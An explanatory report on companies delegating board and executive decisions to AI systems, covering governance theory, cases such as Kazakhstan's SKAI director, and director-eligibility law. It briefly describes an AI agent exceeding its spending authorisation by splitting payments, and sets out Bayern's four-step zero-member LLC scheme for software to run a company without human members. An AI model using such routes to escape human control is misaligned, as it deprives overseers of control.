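# Delegating Executive and Board-Level Decisions to AI Systems

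## How companies make decisions, and what it means to delegate them to AI

A company is a legal person. It can own property, sign contracts and owe money, but people have to decide what it does, and company law divides that work among shareholders, a board of directors and executives. Some companies have begun to delegate parts of the directors' and executives' work to AI systems, most of them built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to read, write and operate software. The delegation can be slight, as when a finance department asks a program for a sales forecast, or nearly complete, as when an AI system sets prices, hires staff and pays suppliers without anyone's approval.

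### Who decides what

Shareholders put up the money and elect the directors, but they do not run the business. Many companies incorporate in the US state of Delaware, so its law carries unusual weight. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company or directs those who do. It acts by majority vote, and holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove any director, with or without cause. Shareholders keep a vote on only a few other matters, such as the choice of auditor, mergers and new issues of stock (Fama and Jensen, 1983, *Separation of Ownership and Control*).

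The board in turn leaves daily business to a chief executive and other officers. Under the G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance, an international standard that the OECD (2023) last revised in June 2023, the board keeps the larger matters. It guides strategy, selects and, if necessary, replaces the chief executive, and oversees major spending and acquisitions. Some countries split these functions between a supervisory board, often with employee representatives, and a management board of executives.

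Suppose a company that makes industrial pumps is considering buying a rival for $50 million in cash, a purchase small enough to need no shareholder vote. Fama and Jensen divide such a decision into four steps. The chief executive finds the rival and proposes the purchase (initiation). The board approves or rejects it (ratification). The executives negotiate, sign, pay and combine the two workforces (implementation). Some years later, the board compares the results with what was promised, and adjusts the chief executive's pay or looks for a new chief executive (monitoring). Fama and Jensen argue that organisations run by people who do not bear the financial consequences survive largely because they separate initiation and implementation from ratification and monitoring, so that nobody has the final word on their own proposals.

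### The principal–agent problem and the duties of directors

Economists call a party who makes decisions on another's behalf the agent, and the other party the principal. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), quoted in Bocconi Fintech Lab's *Agency Theory*, gave the standard definition of their relationship as a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service that "involves delegating some decision making authority". This creates a problem because the two want different things and the principal cannot easily monitor the agent. For example, a chief executive may favor the $50 million purchase because bigger companies pay their chief executives more, regardless of whether it benefits the shareholders.

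Votes and pay schemes deal with part of this problem. The law deals with another part through fiduciary duties, the duties of someone entrusted with another's affairs. *The Delaware Way*, a guide from the state of Delaware, describes two of these duties and a rule that limits how courts enforce them.

- The **duty of care** requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts before they decide, and to review critically what management gives them. Delaware courts normally step in only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful fiduciary would do.
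- The **duty of loyalty** requires directors to act in good faith for the company and its stockholders and not for themselves. A director who secretly owned shares in the rival would break it by voting for the purchase. So would a board that had the company break the law because breaking it paid.
- Under the **business judgment rule**, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and with due care, so long as most of them had no conflicting interest. If the pump maker's directors studied the accounts, questioned the price and voted honestly, and the rival's biggest customer then left, the shareholders would bear the loss.

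All of this assumes that directors can read, doubt and be disloyal. How it applies when they rely on an AI system is a separate legal question.

### What an AI agent is

The word "agent" also has a meaning in computing, so this report uses "economic agent" for the first meaning wherever the two might be confused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines AI agents as systems designed to pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language, by using tools such as memory, a web browser and control of a computer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 commercial products, included only systems that could work with little supervision, break a high-level objective into steps, change things outside the conversation, and cope with vague or unfamiliar instructions.

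The pump maker could use three kinds of program. A forecasting program uses the rival's past sales to estimate next year's. A chatbot asked whether $50 million is a fair price replies with an argument. An AI agent told to find a good acquisition searches company registers, writes to brokers, builds a valuation and, if it has the passwords, sends the offer. Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often cause harm only when a person acts on what they produce, whereas an agent can cause it directly.

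The step from forecast to recommendation matters too, even before any system acts, because a busy manager can adopt a recommendation whole. Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, observes in *Behavioural feasible set* that a prediction is one input to a manager's judgement, while a language model's recommendation is a proposed action with its reasons attached.

How much an agent does alone is partly a choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by the role left to the human user. The user may be an operator who directs the work, a collaborator who shares it, a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences, an approver who signs off on consequential actions, or an observer who can only watch the agent and switch it off. The same model can work at any of these levels, so a mediocre agent running unattended has more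 autonomy than a very capable one that must ask before each action. A company therefore cannot work out from a model's test scores how much it ought to delegate.

### Five degrees of delegation

Feng and colleagues describe one user and one agent, but what an AI system can do to a company depends on the position it holds there. The possibilities fall into five degrees of delegation.

A **tool** answers single questions from staff. An **AI adviser** studies the whole matter and recommends what to do, but has no vote or power to act. A **non-voting observer** has a permanent place at board meetings, receives the papers for every item, and can comment without being asked. An **AI director** has a seat and a vote. An **AI executive** runs part or all of the business and can spend the company's money and sign contracts in its name. Companies have announced AI appointments to several of these roles,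 though Delaware, for example, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human.

| Degree | Who gathers the facts | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can stop the $50 million purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Staff, with AI output on single points | Chief executive | Board | Chief executive, by not proposing it; board, by voting no |
| AI adviser | Mostly the AI system, from documents staff supply | AI system, to the chief executive or the board | Board | Chief executive or board, by rejecting the advice |
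| Non-voting observer | Staff; the AI system receives the same papers | Chief executive, with comments from the AI system | Human directors | Human directors; the AI system can only object |
| AI director | Staff, plus any analysis the AI system adds | Chief executive | Majority of the board, the AI system casting one vote | Majority of the board |
| AI executive | AI system | AI system | AI system within its spending limit, board above it | Board, if it hears in time; whoever controls the system's accounts and passwords |

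The table does not strictly rank AI systems by how much power they have. On a board of seven, an AI director's vote changes the result only when the other six split evenly. An AI adviser with no vote may influence the outcome far more if it wrote the only analysis the directors read.

An AI executive's spending limit largely determines whether the board reviews a purchase before it is made. If the limit is $1 million, the AI must propose any larger purchase to the board, as a human chief executive would. If the limit is $100 million, the board may learn of a purchase below that amount only after the money is spent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system's technical access can exceed its authorisation, and that written restrictions work only where procedures and technical controls enforce them. A $1 million limit in a board resolution will not stop an agent whose bank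 login allows it to spend $50 million, or one that makes fifty payments of $1 million each.

### Formal and real authority

A well-developed theory of the influential adviser predates language models. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart, because her own uninformed choice would probably be worse.

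In their model a principal and an economic agent look into several projects that seem alike at first. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the agent with probability *e*, and each can raise the odds by working harder. The principal's best project would earn her *B*. The agent's favourite would earn her, on average, only *αB*, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their aims match. When she has informed herself she picks her own best project. When she has not, and the agent has, she approves what the agent proposes. Her expected payoff is therefore

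*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own inquiries.

In the pump maker's case, the board is the principal and an AI adviser is the agent. The AI system's "favourite" here means only the option that its training and instructions lead it to recommend. Suppose, for illustration, that the best use of the $50 million would gain the company $10 million, that *α* is 0.8, and that the directors learn enough to judge the options one time in five, while the AI system does so nine times in ten. The directors' own judgement then settles 20% of such decisions and the AI system's recommendation settles 72%. In the remaining 8%, nobody knows enough and the company buys nothing. The board votes on every decision and so keeps all of the formal authority, but it has real authority only in the 20% that its own judgement settles.

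The model also explains how a board can get into this position without anyone being lazy. The directors' benefit from informing themselves is proportional to (1 − *αe*)*B*. In the example, that quantity is $6 million if the AI system understands the matter half the time and $2.8 million if it does so nine times in ten. The better the adviser, the less the directors gain from their own inquiry, so sensible directors will do less of it. Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency have the same effect. A board is more likely to approve without inquiry when it has thirty items on its agenda or when a seller wants an answer by Friday.

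Some of the theory applies poorly to AI. Aghion and Tirole's main reason for giving a subordinate the formal right to decide is that people work harder on proposals that nobody can overrule. A company doesn't need to motivate software this way, so that argument for moving from an AI adviser to an AI executive loses most of its force, and the case must rest on speed and the directors' lack of time. The model also assumes that *α* is known, but directors who always approve an AI system's proposals have little to estimate it from except results, which may take years to arrive. The right to refuse is still useful, even to a board that knows nothing about the projects. In a variant of the model where one project would lose money, the principal can withhold approval until the agent produces checkable evidence that its proposal is not that one.

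Human boards are not fully independent of management either. In *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) read the board minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Management gave the boards a single option on 99% of the issues they discussed, and the boards disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time. But in 63% of meetings, the board asked for more information, took some initiative or declined to vote with the chief executive at least once. A low rate of disagreement is hard to interpret because, as Aghion and Tirole remark, subordinates don't bother to make proposals they expect to be rejected. A chief executive who drops a doubtful purchase before the meeting is responding to the board's real authority, but the minutes don't record this. Whether an AI adviser would hold back proposals in the same way depends on how it is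 built and instructed.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), written about research teams, gives a usable test for telling a real approval from a rubber stamp: the person approving must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. The pump maker's directors would fail this test if they saw only the AI system's summary. They might also fail it, less obviously, if the chief executive's staff drafted the proposal with a certain model and the directors then asked the same model whether the proposal was sound. Initiation and ratification, which Fama and Jensen thought it so important to separate, would then be separate only formally.

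Park adds the company that sells the model, a party the older theory did not have to consider. This vendor has already shaped what the model will recommend through alignment, the training that steers it towards values such as honesty and harm avoidance. A board cannot change that training the way it can change a human manager's incentives. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment on 20 two-option business scenarios, and the aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave good reason to. For commercial models, the evidence is only indirect because outsiders cannot test the unaligned versions.

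### Why these decisions differ from tasks

An AI system that reconciles invoices well has shown that it can do a task that somebody has defined and whose results somebody can check the same afternoon. Directors considering the purchase of the rival have no such defined question. They could use their $50 million to buy this rival, buy a different one or build a factory, or they could return the money to shareholders. The quality of the decision depends heavily on which of these options anyone thought to examine.

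It also takes years to learn whether a major purchase was a good decision, and the result can still be unclear. If profits are up after three years, the purchase may have been wise, or the price of steel may have fallen. The business judgment rule suits such decisions because it directs courts to review how the directors decided rather than how the decision turned out. But these results provide little evidence about how well an AI system decides, especially since a company may make only one such purchase in a decade, compared with the thousands of invoices it reconciles each month.

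The cost of undoing a mistake also matters. Aghion and Tirole describe what they call contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal may step in afterwards at a cost. This works well for an AI executive that sets pump prices, because a bad price can be corrected the next day. But suppose the AI executive has bought the rival for $50 million and the company could resell it for only $30 million. The board would do better to keep the rival even if it turned out to be worth only $31 million, so the power to reverse the decision helps only if the rival is worth less than $30 million to the company.

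Finally, these decisions affect groups whose interests conflict. The purchase may close one of two factories, worry the banks that lent to the pump maker, and leave customers with one supplier fewer. The OECD expects boards to deal fairly with the workforce, creditors, customers, suppliers and affected communities while acting in the interest of the company and its shareholders, but it gives no formula for doing so. Companies have long treated such decisions differently. Aghion and Tirole note that headquarters traditionally kept long-term investment and bargaining with unions for itself, and left purchasing and manufacturing to the divisions, whose choices there affected few others. An AI system that recommends the purchase has to weigh the interests of all these groups against each other. When Park had models rank stakeholders, alignment training changed the order, so a board that adopts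 the recommendation may also be adopting a software vendor's view of who should come first.

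## AI systems that have been given seats or advisory roles on boards

Most public information about AI systems in boardrooms comes from the organisations that put them there or the companies that sell them. Announcements usually include the system's title and a list of its abilities, but rarely include what it produced at a given meeting, whether anyone disagreed with it, or what happened next. The titles range from assistant to chief executive and are a poor guide to a system's influence.

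### Board tools and advisers

Diligent, which sells software for sharing board papers and running meetings, now offers directors a board bot. In *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), its chief executive, Brian Stafford, says clients ask for AI specialists, such as an expert on the Middle East or sustainability, to fill gaps in directors' knowledge. Some executives create digital replicas of their colleagues to rehearse difficult meetings. At one company that makes many acquisitions, a director has an AI system argue against every deal. In all these uses, a person decides what to ask the AI and can ignore its answer.

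In April 2026 the British bank Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, to acknowledge using an AI agent for boardroom work. Executives and directors reportedly use it to plan agendas, analyse issues before senior meetings and counter their own biases. Chourasia (2026), in *Can a Machine Fulfil a Director's Fiduciary Duty*, adds that the agent reviews confidential papers and has no vote. Bana and Julka (2026), in *The rise of AI board members*, describe it as a pilot.

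Planning agendas may be the most influential part of the job. Directors can argue with a bad analysis, but they are much less likely to notice that a subject was left off the agenda. The chair can add a missing item, but only if the chair thinks of it.

In 2024 the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales, an Australian property industry body, appointed an AI system called "Alice Ing" as a virtual adviser to its board. According to Bana and Julka, the institute wanted to use the system's wide knowledge of property data to remove the directors' blind spots. They give no example of advice that Alice Ing produced or that the board followed, so the appointment is evidence of little beyond what the institute hoped for.

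### A non-voting observer

International Holding Company (IHC), a large investment group in Abu Dhabi, announced in February 2024 that an AI system called Aiden Insight would join its board as a non-voting observer. The Abu Dhabi technology company G42 developed the system. IHC said it would continuously analyze data, assess risk, support strategic planning, track innovation, and monitor ethics and compliance.

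Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, drawing on an article in Harvard Business Review, writes that Aiden Insight monitors the live discussion, identifies its themes and offers data and proposals as the directors talk, all of which they can disregard. This account again lists functions without identifying a decision that Aiden Insight changed. In November 2026, Pippa Begg, who runs the board software company Board Intelligence, was still telling Birchall that AI could "eventually" sit in on meetings and interrupt directors who were falling into a trap, which is slightly odd if Aiden Insight was already doing something similar. Either IHC was more than two years ahead of the people who sell such software, or Aiden Insight interrupts less than its description suggests.

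### Seats on investment committees

Investment funds have given AI systems seats on the committees that choose investments. These committees usually sit below the board, so the legal rules on who may be a director need not apply to their members.

Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, introduced a system called MAIA (Mubadala AI & Analytics) as a member of its investment committee in early 2026. Chourasia reports the appointment in one sentence and doesn't say whether membership includes a vote. This matters because a member that only comments on proposals is an adviser, while one whose approval the committee needs could block an investment.

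VITAL is the oldest case. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund, appointed it in 2014 to analyse biotechnology investments. Bana and Julka, relying on a 2017 article in Nikkei Asia, say that VITAL evaluated more than 50 risk parameters, earned voting rights on investment decisions, and helped steer the fund away from financial collapse.

VITAL assessed each candidate company against a list of risks and produced a verdict, which the fund's partners could call a vote. Its power depended on whether they had bound themselves to follow that verdict. If they refused to invest wherever VITAL's assessment was poor, the program had a veto, which is more powerful than one vote among several. If they only counted its verdict alongside their own, it had less power than the analyst who chose which companies to assess. Bana and Julka do not say which arrangement the fund used.

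### SKAI, a voting member of a state fund's board

The most fully documented case is Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's $96 billion sovereign wealth fund (Smolina, *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, 2026). The fund holds large companies in oil and gas, mining, transport, energy and communications. The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board. On 26 September 2025, the day after an assistant to the president left the board, the government elected SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to it. The fund presented SKAI to the president at a technology forum the following week, and its announcement, *First in the Region* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025), called the system a digital independent director with voting rights.

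SKAI runs on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. The fund says SKAI analyses internal and external regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other documents the fund has accumulated. The prime minister's office says in *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) that the system holds all board documents from 2008 onward and was "trained accordingly". Holding the documents and being trained on them may be different things. A model that can look up an old decision can quote it accurately, but a model trained on old decisions tends to reproduce the habits behind them, which fits poorly with the role of an independent director.

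SKAI runs in a closed environment on a supercomputer that belongs to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. This keeps confidential papers inside the country, but it also means that a company the board oversees operates the computer that SKAI, one of the board's directors, depends on. Ospanov, a lawyer at the Central Asian firm Unicase, points out that people have to load SKAI's documents and set up its participation in each meeting. If those people report to the fund's management, then management controls the information given to a director that is supposed to supervise it.

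SKAI first took part in a board meeting in October 2025, when the directors reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year, as the fund reported in *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). According to the prime minister's office, SKAI presented figures on purchases from domestic producers. These purchases had reached 721 billion tenge, 75% more than a year earlier, and SKAI forecast that they would end the year well above plan, partly because of an order for locomotives. In the same passage, the number of contracts rises from 414 to 7,227 while the number of suppliers falls from 516 to 497. One of these figures may be a misprint, but if not, a careful director would have asked about it.

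That contribution did not require a director, since a procurement department could have supplied the numbers. The meeting ended with instructions to management to support domestic producers more, a policy the prime minister had already urged the board to adopt.

Birchall quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting, but not as saying how it voted. The board then had six human members, according to the membership dates in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of its annual report for 2025. The board decides by simple majority, so if everyone voted, SKAI could have decided the outcome only when the human members were split three to three. SKAI also had no seat on the audit committee or the nomination and remuneration committee, where a few directors examine the accounts and executives' pay before the full board considers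 them.

The annual report records that SKAI took part in six of its seven meetings that year. It doesn't explain why SKAI missed one, saying only that absent members had "objective reasons". The board met 21 times in 2025, five times in person and 16 times in absentia, with directors voting by returning ballots. Since SKAI took part in six meetings and only five were in person, it must have taken part in at least one absentee vote, and somebody must have completed its ballot.

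### The legal dispute over SKAI

Ospanov had raised this difficulty. Kazakhstan's law on joint stock companies forbids directors to delegate their functions, and a court could decide that an employee who signs SKAI's ballot is voting in its place. He also asked whether SKAI's ballot should count towards the quorum, the minimum number of participants for a valid vote.

The more basic objection is that the same law allows only natural persons to be directors. An association of minority shareholders raised this with the fund, which replied that it is governed by a special statute under which its sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov found the reply weak because the special statute specifies who elects the directors but not who is eligible, and ordinary company law applies to anything the statute doesn't cover. If the fund's reading were right, the government could presumably elect another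 company to the board too, which Kazakhstan's ordinary company law does not allow. Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator has since agreed with the objectors that the appointment breaches national law.

SKAI nevertheless kept its seat. This may be partly because few people can challenge a board decision in court. A shareholder can, but the only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. A director can only after missing the meeting or voting against the decision. Outside investors have more at stake, because the board sets the terms of large bond issues and approves purchases of 10% or more of other companies. Ospanov advised them to get written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision in which SKAI took part.

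Official descriptions of SKAI have become more modest over time. In September 2025 the fund notified the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that the government had elected an independent director. The later web page Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* counts eight members, four of them independent, and all four are human. An appendix to the annual report from Samruk-Kazyna calls SKAI a new "tool" for transparency. (The exchange, on the other hand, in KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), put the board at "eight people", a total that is right only if SKAI is one of them.)

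The most careful wording is in a draft prospectus for foreign investors, which Kazakhstan's national railway, owned by the fund, filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange in June 2026. Its chapter on the fund, *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, describes SKAI as an "additional member on a pilot basis" whose purpose is to improve transparency and the quality of decisions. The passage doesn't mention a vote. Calling SKAI additional may be legally useful, since it suggests that the board is complete without it. The fund could strengthen that position by recording whether each decision would have passed on the human votes alone.

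The pilot's future now depends on new management. In December 2026, after a corruption scandal, the government began another overhaul of the fund, and Zhenis Kassymbek became its head (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). President Tokayev ordered a review of the managers' performance by 31 March 2027. He also said that AI must not turn into a toy, though he was talking about the whole economy, not SKAI (Ак Жайык, *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*). The scandal is weak evidence about SKAI, which had one vote, no committee work and little time. But SKAI's stated purpose was transparency, and the past year is hardly evidence that it achieved this.

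### Tang Yu, a chief executive by title

Tang Yu, an AI-powered "virtual humanoid", received the highest title of these systems. In August 2022 NetDragon, a Chinese online games company, announced that Tang Yu had become rotating chief executive of its subsidiary Fujian NetDragon Websoft, a post that several holders fill in turn. The company said that Tang Yu would speed up work processes and provide data and analysis for daily decisions and risk management. That describes an AI adviser, perhaps combined with software that routes documents for approval. The title alone does not establish that Tang Yu had an AI executive's power to act without approval.

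### How common such use is

Boards rarely give AI systems a seat with a vote. Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the recruitment firm Odgers, told Birchall he knew of boards that had done so, but that it was "very uncommon". Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year in 25 countries, said AI mostly summarises papers and tidies up minutes. Both were giving impressions rather than counts, though IQ-EQ works with many boards.

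The available surveys don't measure how many boards have delegated decisions to AI, and several of their sponsors have something to sell. Board Intelligence, Begg's company, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, and found that 49% of directors say their board is actively reviewing which decisions should stay with humans as AI improves. The company sells AI software to boards, so it benefits if the subject seems urgent, and the people who answered its survey may be unusually interested in AI. Even at face value, the figure covers only boards that are discussing a limit, which may not have delegated any decisions.

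Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed nearly 1,000 senior executives for its *2026 AI Impact Survey*. Chourasia cites its findings that almost 75% of boards had approved major AI investments, while 48% had set no expectations for governing AI and 46% had not made AI risk part of their regular oversight. These answers concern how boards supervise AI elsewhere in the company, but they suggest that many boards that might adopt an AI adviser have not yet decided how to oversee the AI they have already paid for.

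A study by SAP, a large business software company, found that about 74% of executives trusted business advice from AI more than advice from colleagues or friends. Bana and Julka cite the figure without giving the sample size. If it is close to right, it matters more than the number of official board seats AI systems hold, because executives who trust a system that much will present its recommendations to the board as their own.

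### The case for these appointments

The strongest argument for using AI systems on boards is that they can read more than directors can. Samruk-Kazyna's board considered 79 matters in 2025, and hardly any director can remember everything the board has decided since 2008. Bana and Julka connect this with a familiar weakness of boards, which learn about the company mainly from the managers they are supposed to supervise. A director with an AI system can check management's account against public disclosures, competitors' results and old board papers, and may find that this year's forecast repeats one that failed three years ago.

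AI can also bring candour to board discussions. Software can argue against every deal without the social consequences a director faces for attacking the chief executive's favourite acquisition, and Stafford says that boards can avoid awkward arguments this way. McEnteggart adds that AI "can call out a director who seems to be deciding against the facts". One director she has known for years has begun to ask questions that would not have come up before.

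In an experiment at Giesswein, an Austrian company, researchers brought AI into executive meetings. According to Bana and Julka's summary, it led the executives to consider alternatives they might otherwise have missed. It helped mainly by disrupting settled habits of thought and slowing the decision down, and the benefit depended on people questioning its output. Because the experiment involved only one company's management team, it can show that the effect is possible but not how often a board should expect it.

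Supporters also point out, correctly, that an AI system has no career to protect. It does not need reappointment or consulting contracts, and it has no social ties to the chief executive. But a board exists in large part to supervise the chief executive, and a system that he buys, configures and can cancel is not independent of him. Stafford told Birchall about a chief executive who, partly joking, said he would immediately replace a couple of his directors with AI. He asked to pay half their fees and explained that he wanted to make them nervous.

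### Objections

Fergana News, a Central Asian news site, asked whether SKAI would help the fund or was simply a publicity stunt. The suspicion is fair for most of these appointments, because the organisations announced them at forums and in press releases, gave the systems names and sometimes faces, and published far less about their work. But a publicised system can still be useful. Lloyds used its system for dull tasks such as agendas and papers, which is where one would expect a useful system to start.

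A more serious worry is that an AI system may seem impartial when it is not. The prime minister's office in Kazakhstan credits SKAI with "accuracy and independence" that reduce the influence of human factors. Freebairn doubts that boards can know this, and asks how anyone could test whether an algorithm's output is right. People still choose the system's training, documents and instructions, and those choices are harder to see than a director's known loyalties, which the other directors can allow for. In Park's experiments, alignment training changed how models ranked a company's stakeholders, which gives the doubt some support.

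Freebairn also fears groupthink if directors rely on a tool that few of them understand. If eight directors prepare for a meeting by asking the same system to summarise the same papers, they will probably arrive with the same few concerns, and each will take the others' agreement as confirmation. McEnteggart's director, who asks new questions, could easily be using the same software. The difference is whether directors use it to look for objections or to avoid reading the papers themselves.

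Chourasia raises two practical difficulties. Directors who are less comfortable with technology may speak less freely when an AI system takes part, and the board would then lose some of the candour that the system was meant to add. Boards also sometimes have to keep information from some of their members, for example during an internal investigation or a hostile takeover, and it is unclear how such a restriction could be applied to a system that reads everything.

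Few of the claimed benefits require giving the AI a vote. An AI adviser can read seventeen years of minutes or argue against a merger as well as an AI director, without putting the board's decisions in legal doubt. Even Begg, who has a commercial interest in getting more AI into boardrooms, told Birchall that a formal legal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

### Whether any appointment has improved a company's results

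No public evidence shows that any of these appointments changed a company's results. The boldest claim is that VITAL helped save its fund from collapse, but it is based on a press account that doesn't compare the fund's decisions with what the partners would have chosen alone. The fund may have survived because it became more cautious about biotechnology, with or without VITAL's influence, or for other reasons.

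Samruk-Kazyna gives figures for the effects of AI in other parts of its business, but not for SKAI's work on the board. *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* credits a system for planning oil production with 12,000 extra tonnes of oil and a gain of 1.5 billion tenge in 2025. It also reports that engineers now take two hours, down from 40, to prepare a decision about injecting water into an oil reservoir. For SKAI's board work, it claims better analysis and continuity. The fund wants AI on its wider platform to support up to 70% of decisions within two years, but this target does not measure whether those decisions improve.

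The contrast exists partly because oil output is easier to measure than a board's judgement. But a board could learn much more than any has published. The system could file its recommendation before the directors discuss a matter, and the board could record where they depart from it and review those cases two or three years later. It would also be useful to know if the directors and the system never disagreed.

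## Whether an AI system can legally be a director or officer

Kazakhstan's regulator objected to SKAI's board seat because the country's company law allows only natural persons to be directors. Most countries have such a rule, as Bana and Julka note, so an AI system that a company calls a director usually is not legally a director. The rules for officers are looser, and a company can give software much of a chief executive's work without appointing it to any office.

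### The rules for directors

The main statutes differ in how many of a company's directors must be human.

| Statute | Who must be human | Can another company be a director? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware General Corporation Law, § 141(b) | Every director | No |
| UK Companies Act 2006, s. 155 | At least one director | Yes, alongside a human |
| German Stock Corporation Act, § 76(3) | Every member of the management board, who must also have full legal capacity | No |
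| Australian Corporations Act 2001, s. 201B | Every director, who must also be at least 18 | No |

The German act applies the same test to the supervisory board in § 100, so an AI system cannot sit on either of a German company's two boards. India's Companies Act 2013 also allows only natural persons on a board, according to Chourasia.

British law is more permissive, because it lets other companies fill every board seat but one. Parliament passed a general ban on corporate directors in 2015, but ministers had not brought it into force ten years later. A British company with one human director still cannot give an AI system the second seat, because the second director must be a human or a legal person such as a company, and an AI system is neither. The UK Supreme Court considered a similar question in 2023, after Stephen Thaler tried to name his AI system DABUS as the inventor on two patent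 applications. The court held that an inventor must be a natural person and that DABUS was not a person at all.

Legal personality has practical uses. Shareholders can sue a director, and a court can order her to pay damages or ban her from other boards. These penalties would not deter software that has no assets or career. It is also unclear what shareholders would be electing. If the pump maker's shareholders elected its AI system and the vendor then replaced the model, the company might have a new director nobody had voted for. Two copies of the model running at once might count as one director or two.

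Using a corporate director to carry out an AI system's decisions still leaves a human involved. Suppose a British pump maker appoints a subsidiary, Pump Advice Ltd, as its second director, and Pump Advice always votes as an AI system recommends. Pump Advice must have a human director of its own, who can refuse to cast the recommended vote.

### The rules for officers

In Delaware, § 142 leaves officers' titles, duties and selection largely to a company's bylaws and board, and it does not require officers to be natural persons, as directors must be. An AI system still doesn't qualify, because an officer is legally the company's agent, meaning a person with authority to act for another. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that courts often follow, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

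Other countries are stricter about some offices. A German company's top executives are the members of its management board, so § 76(3) rules out an AI chief executive as well as an AI director. Australian law requires a company secretary to be an adult human, while a British company can appoint another company as its secretary.

Software can conduct most business even though it is legally only an instrument. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew of it at the time. If the pump maker's AI executive accepts a supplier's offer, the company owes the money just as if its purchasing manager had signed. The law requires a human mainly where someone must be personally accountable. For example, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of a company listed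 in the US to certify its financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A human would have to sign the certification even if an AI system had prepared every figure.

### Directors who always follow the AI system

A human director can ask an AI system how to vote and follow its recommendation every time. Her votes are still valid because she cast them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she keeps formal authority while the AI system acquires real authority. She may be breaching her duties by doing this, but the AI system does not become a director as a result.

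British and Australian law also applies directors' duties to some people who were never validly appointed. A **de facto director** does a director's job without a valid appointment. A **shadow director** is a person whose directions or instructions the board is accustomed to follow. An AI system that the board always obeys would fit the description of a shadow director if it were a person. Because it isn't, a court would have to look for the people or companies behind it.

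In the *Deverell* case, the English Court of Appeal held that advice can count as directions if the board habitually acts on it. Suppose a 40% shareholder in the pump maker supplies its AI adviser and writes its standing instructions, and the directors approve whatever the AI recommends. A court might well treat her as a shadow director. The model's vendor has a much weaker connection, because it supplies the same model to thousands of customers and probably knows nothing about the pump maker's decisions. It might also try to rely on the statutory exception for professional advice, though it is unclear whether software's output would qualify.

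If an AI system's appointment as a director is void, the employee who completes its ballot is the only person doing anything like a director's job, and he might be treated as a director himself. He is probably safe from this if he only copies down the system's answer, but less so if he chooses which papers it is given or asks it again when he dislikes the result.

### Companies with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor, proposed a way around the human director altogether in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and later articles. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business that is a legal person, belongs to "members" instead of shareholders, and needs no board. Its members can arrange its management almost as they like in a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern's method has four steps:

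1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a certain program determines.
3. She transfers to the company the money, computers and rights that the program needs.
4. She withdraws without naming a successor, and the operating agreement provides that the company will carry on without members.

An LLC is a legal person, so software that controls one can own property, sign contracts and sue through it without becoming a legal person itself. The obvious obstacle is that, under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argued that this is only a default rule. The act lists the provisions that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule isn't on the list.

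Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019) that courts would be unlikely to accept this reading. The act's definitions support him. They describe an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is doubtful that one can continue to govern a company with no members. Bayern answered this kind of objection in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), arguing that legislatures made LLC law flexible on purpose and that courts usually enforce unusual arrangements that the statutes permit. Courts have not settled the question. Even if Bayern is right about the statutes, the company would have practical trouble, because a bank will normally want to identify a human who controls the account.

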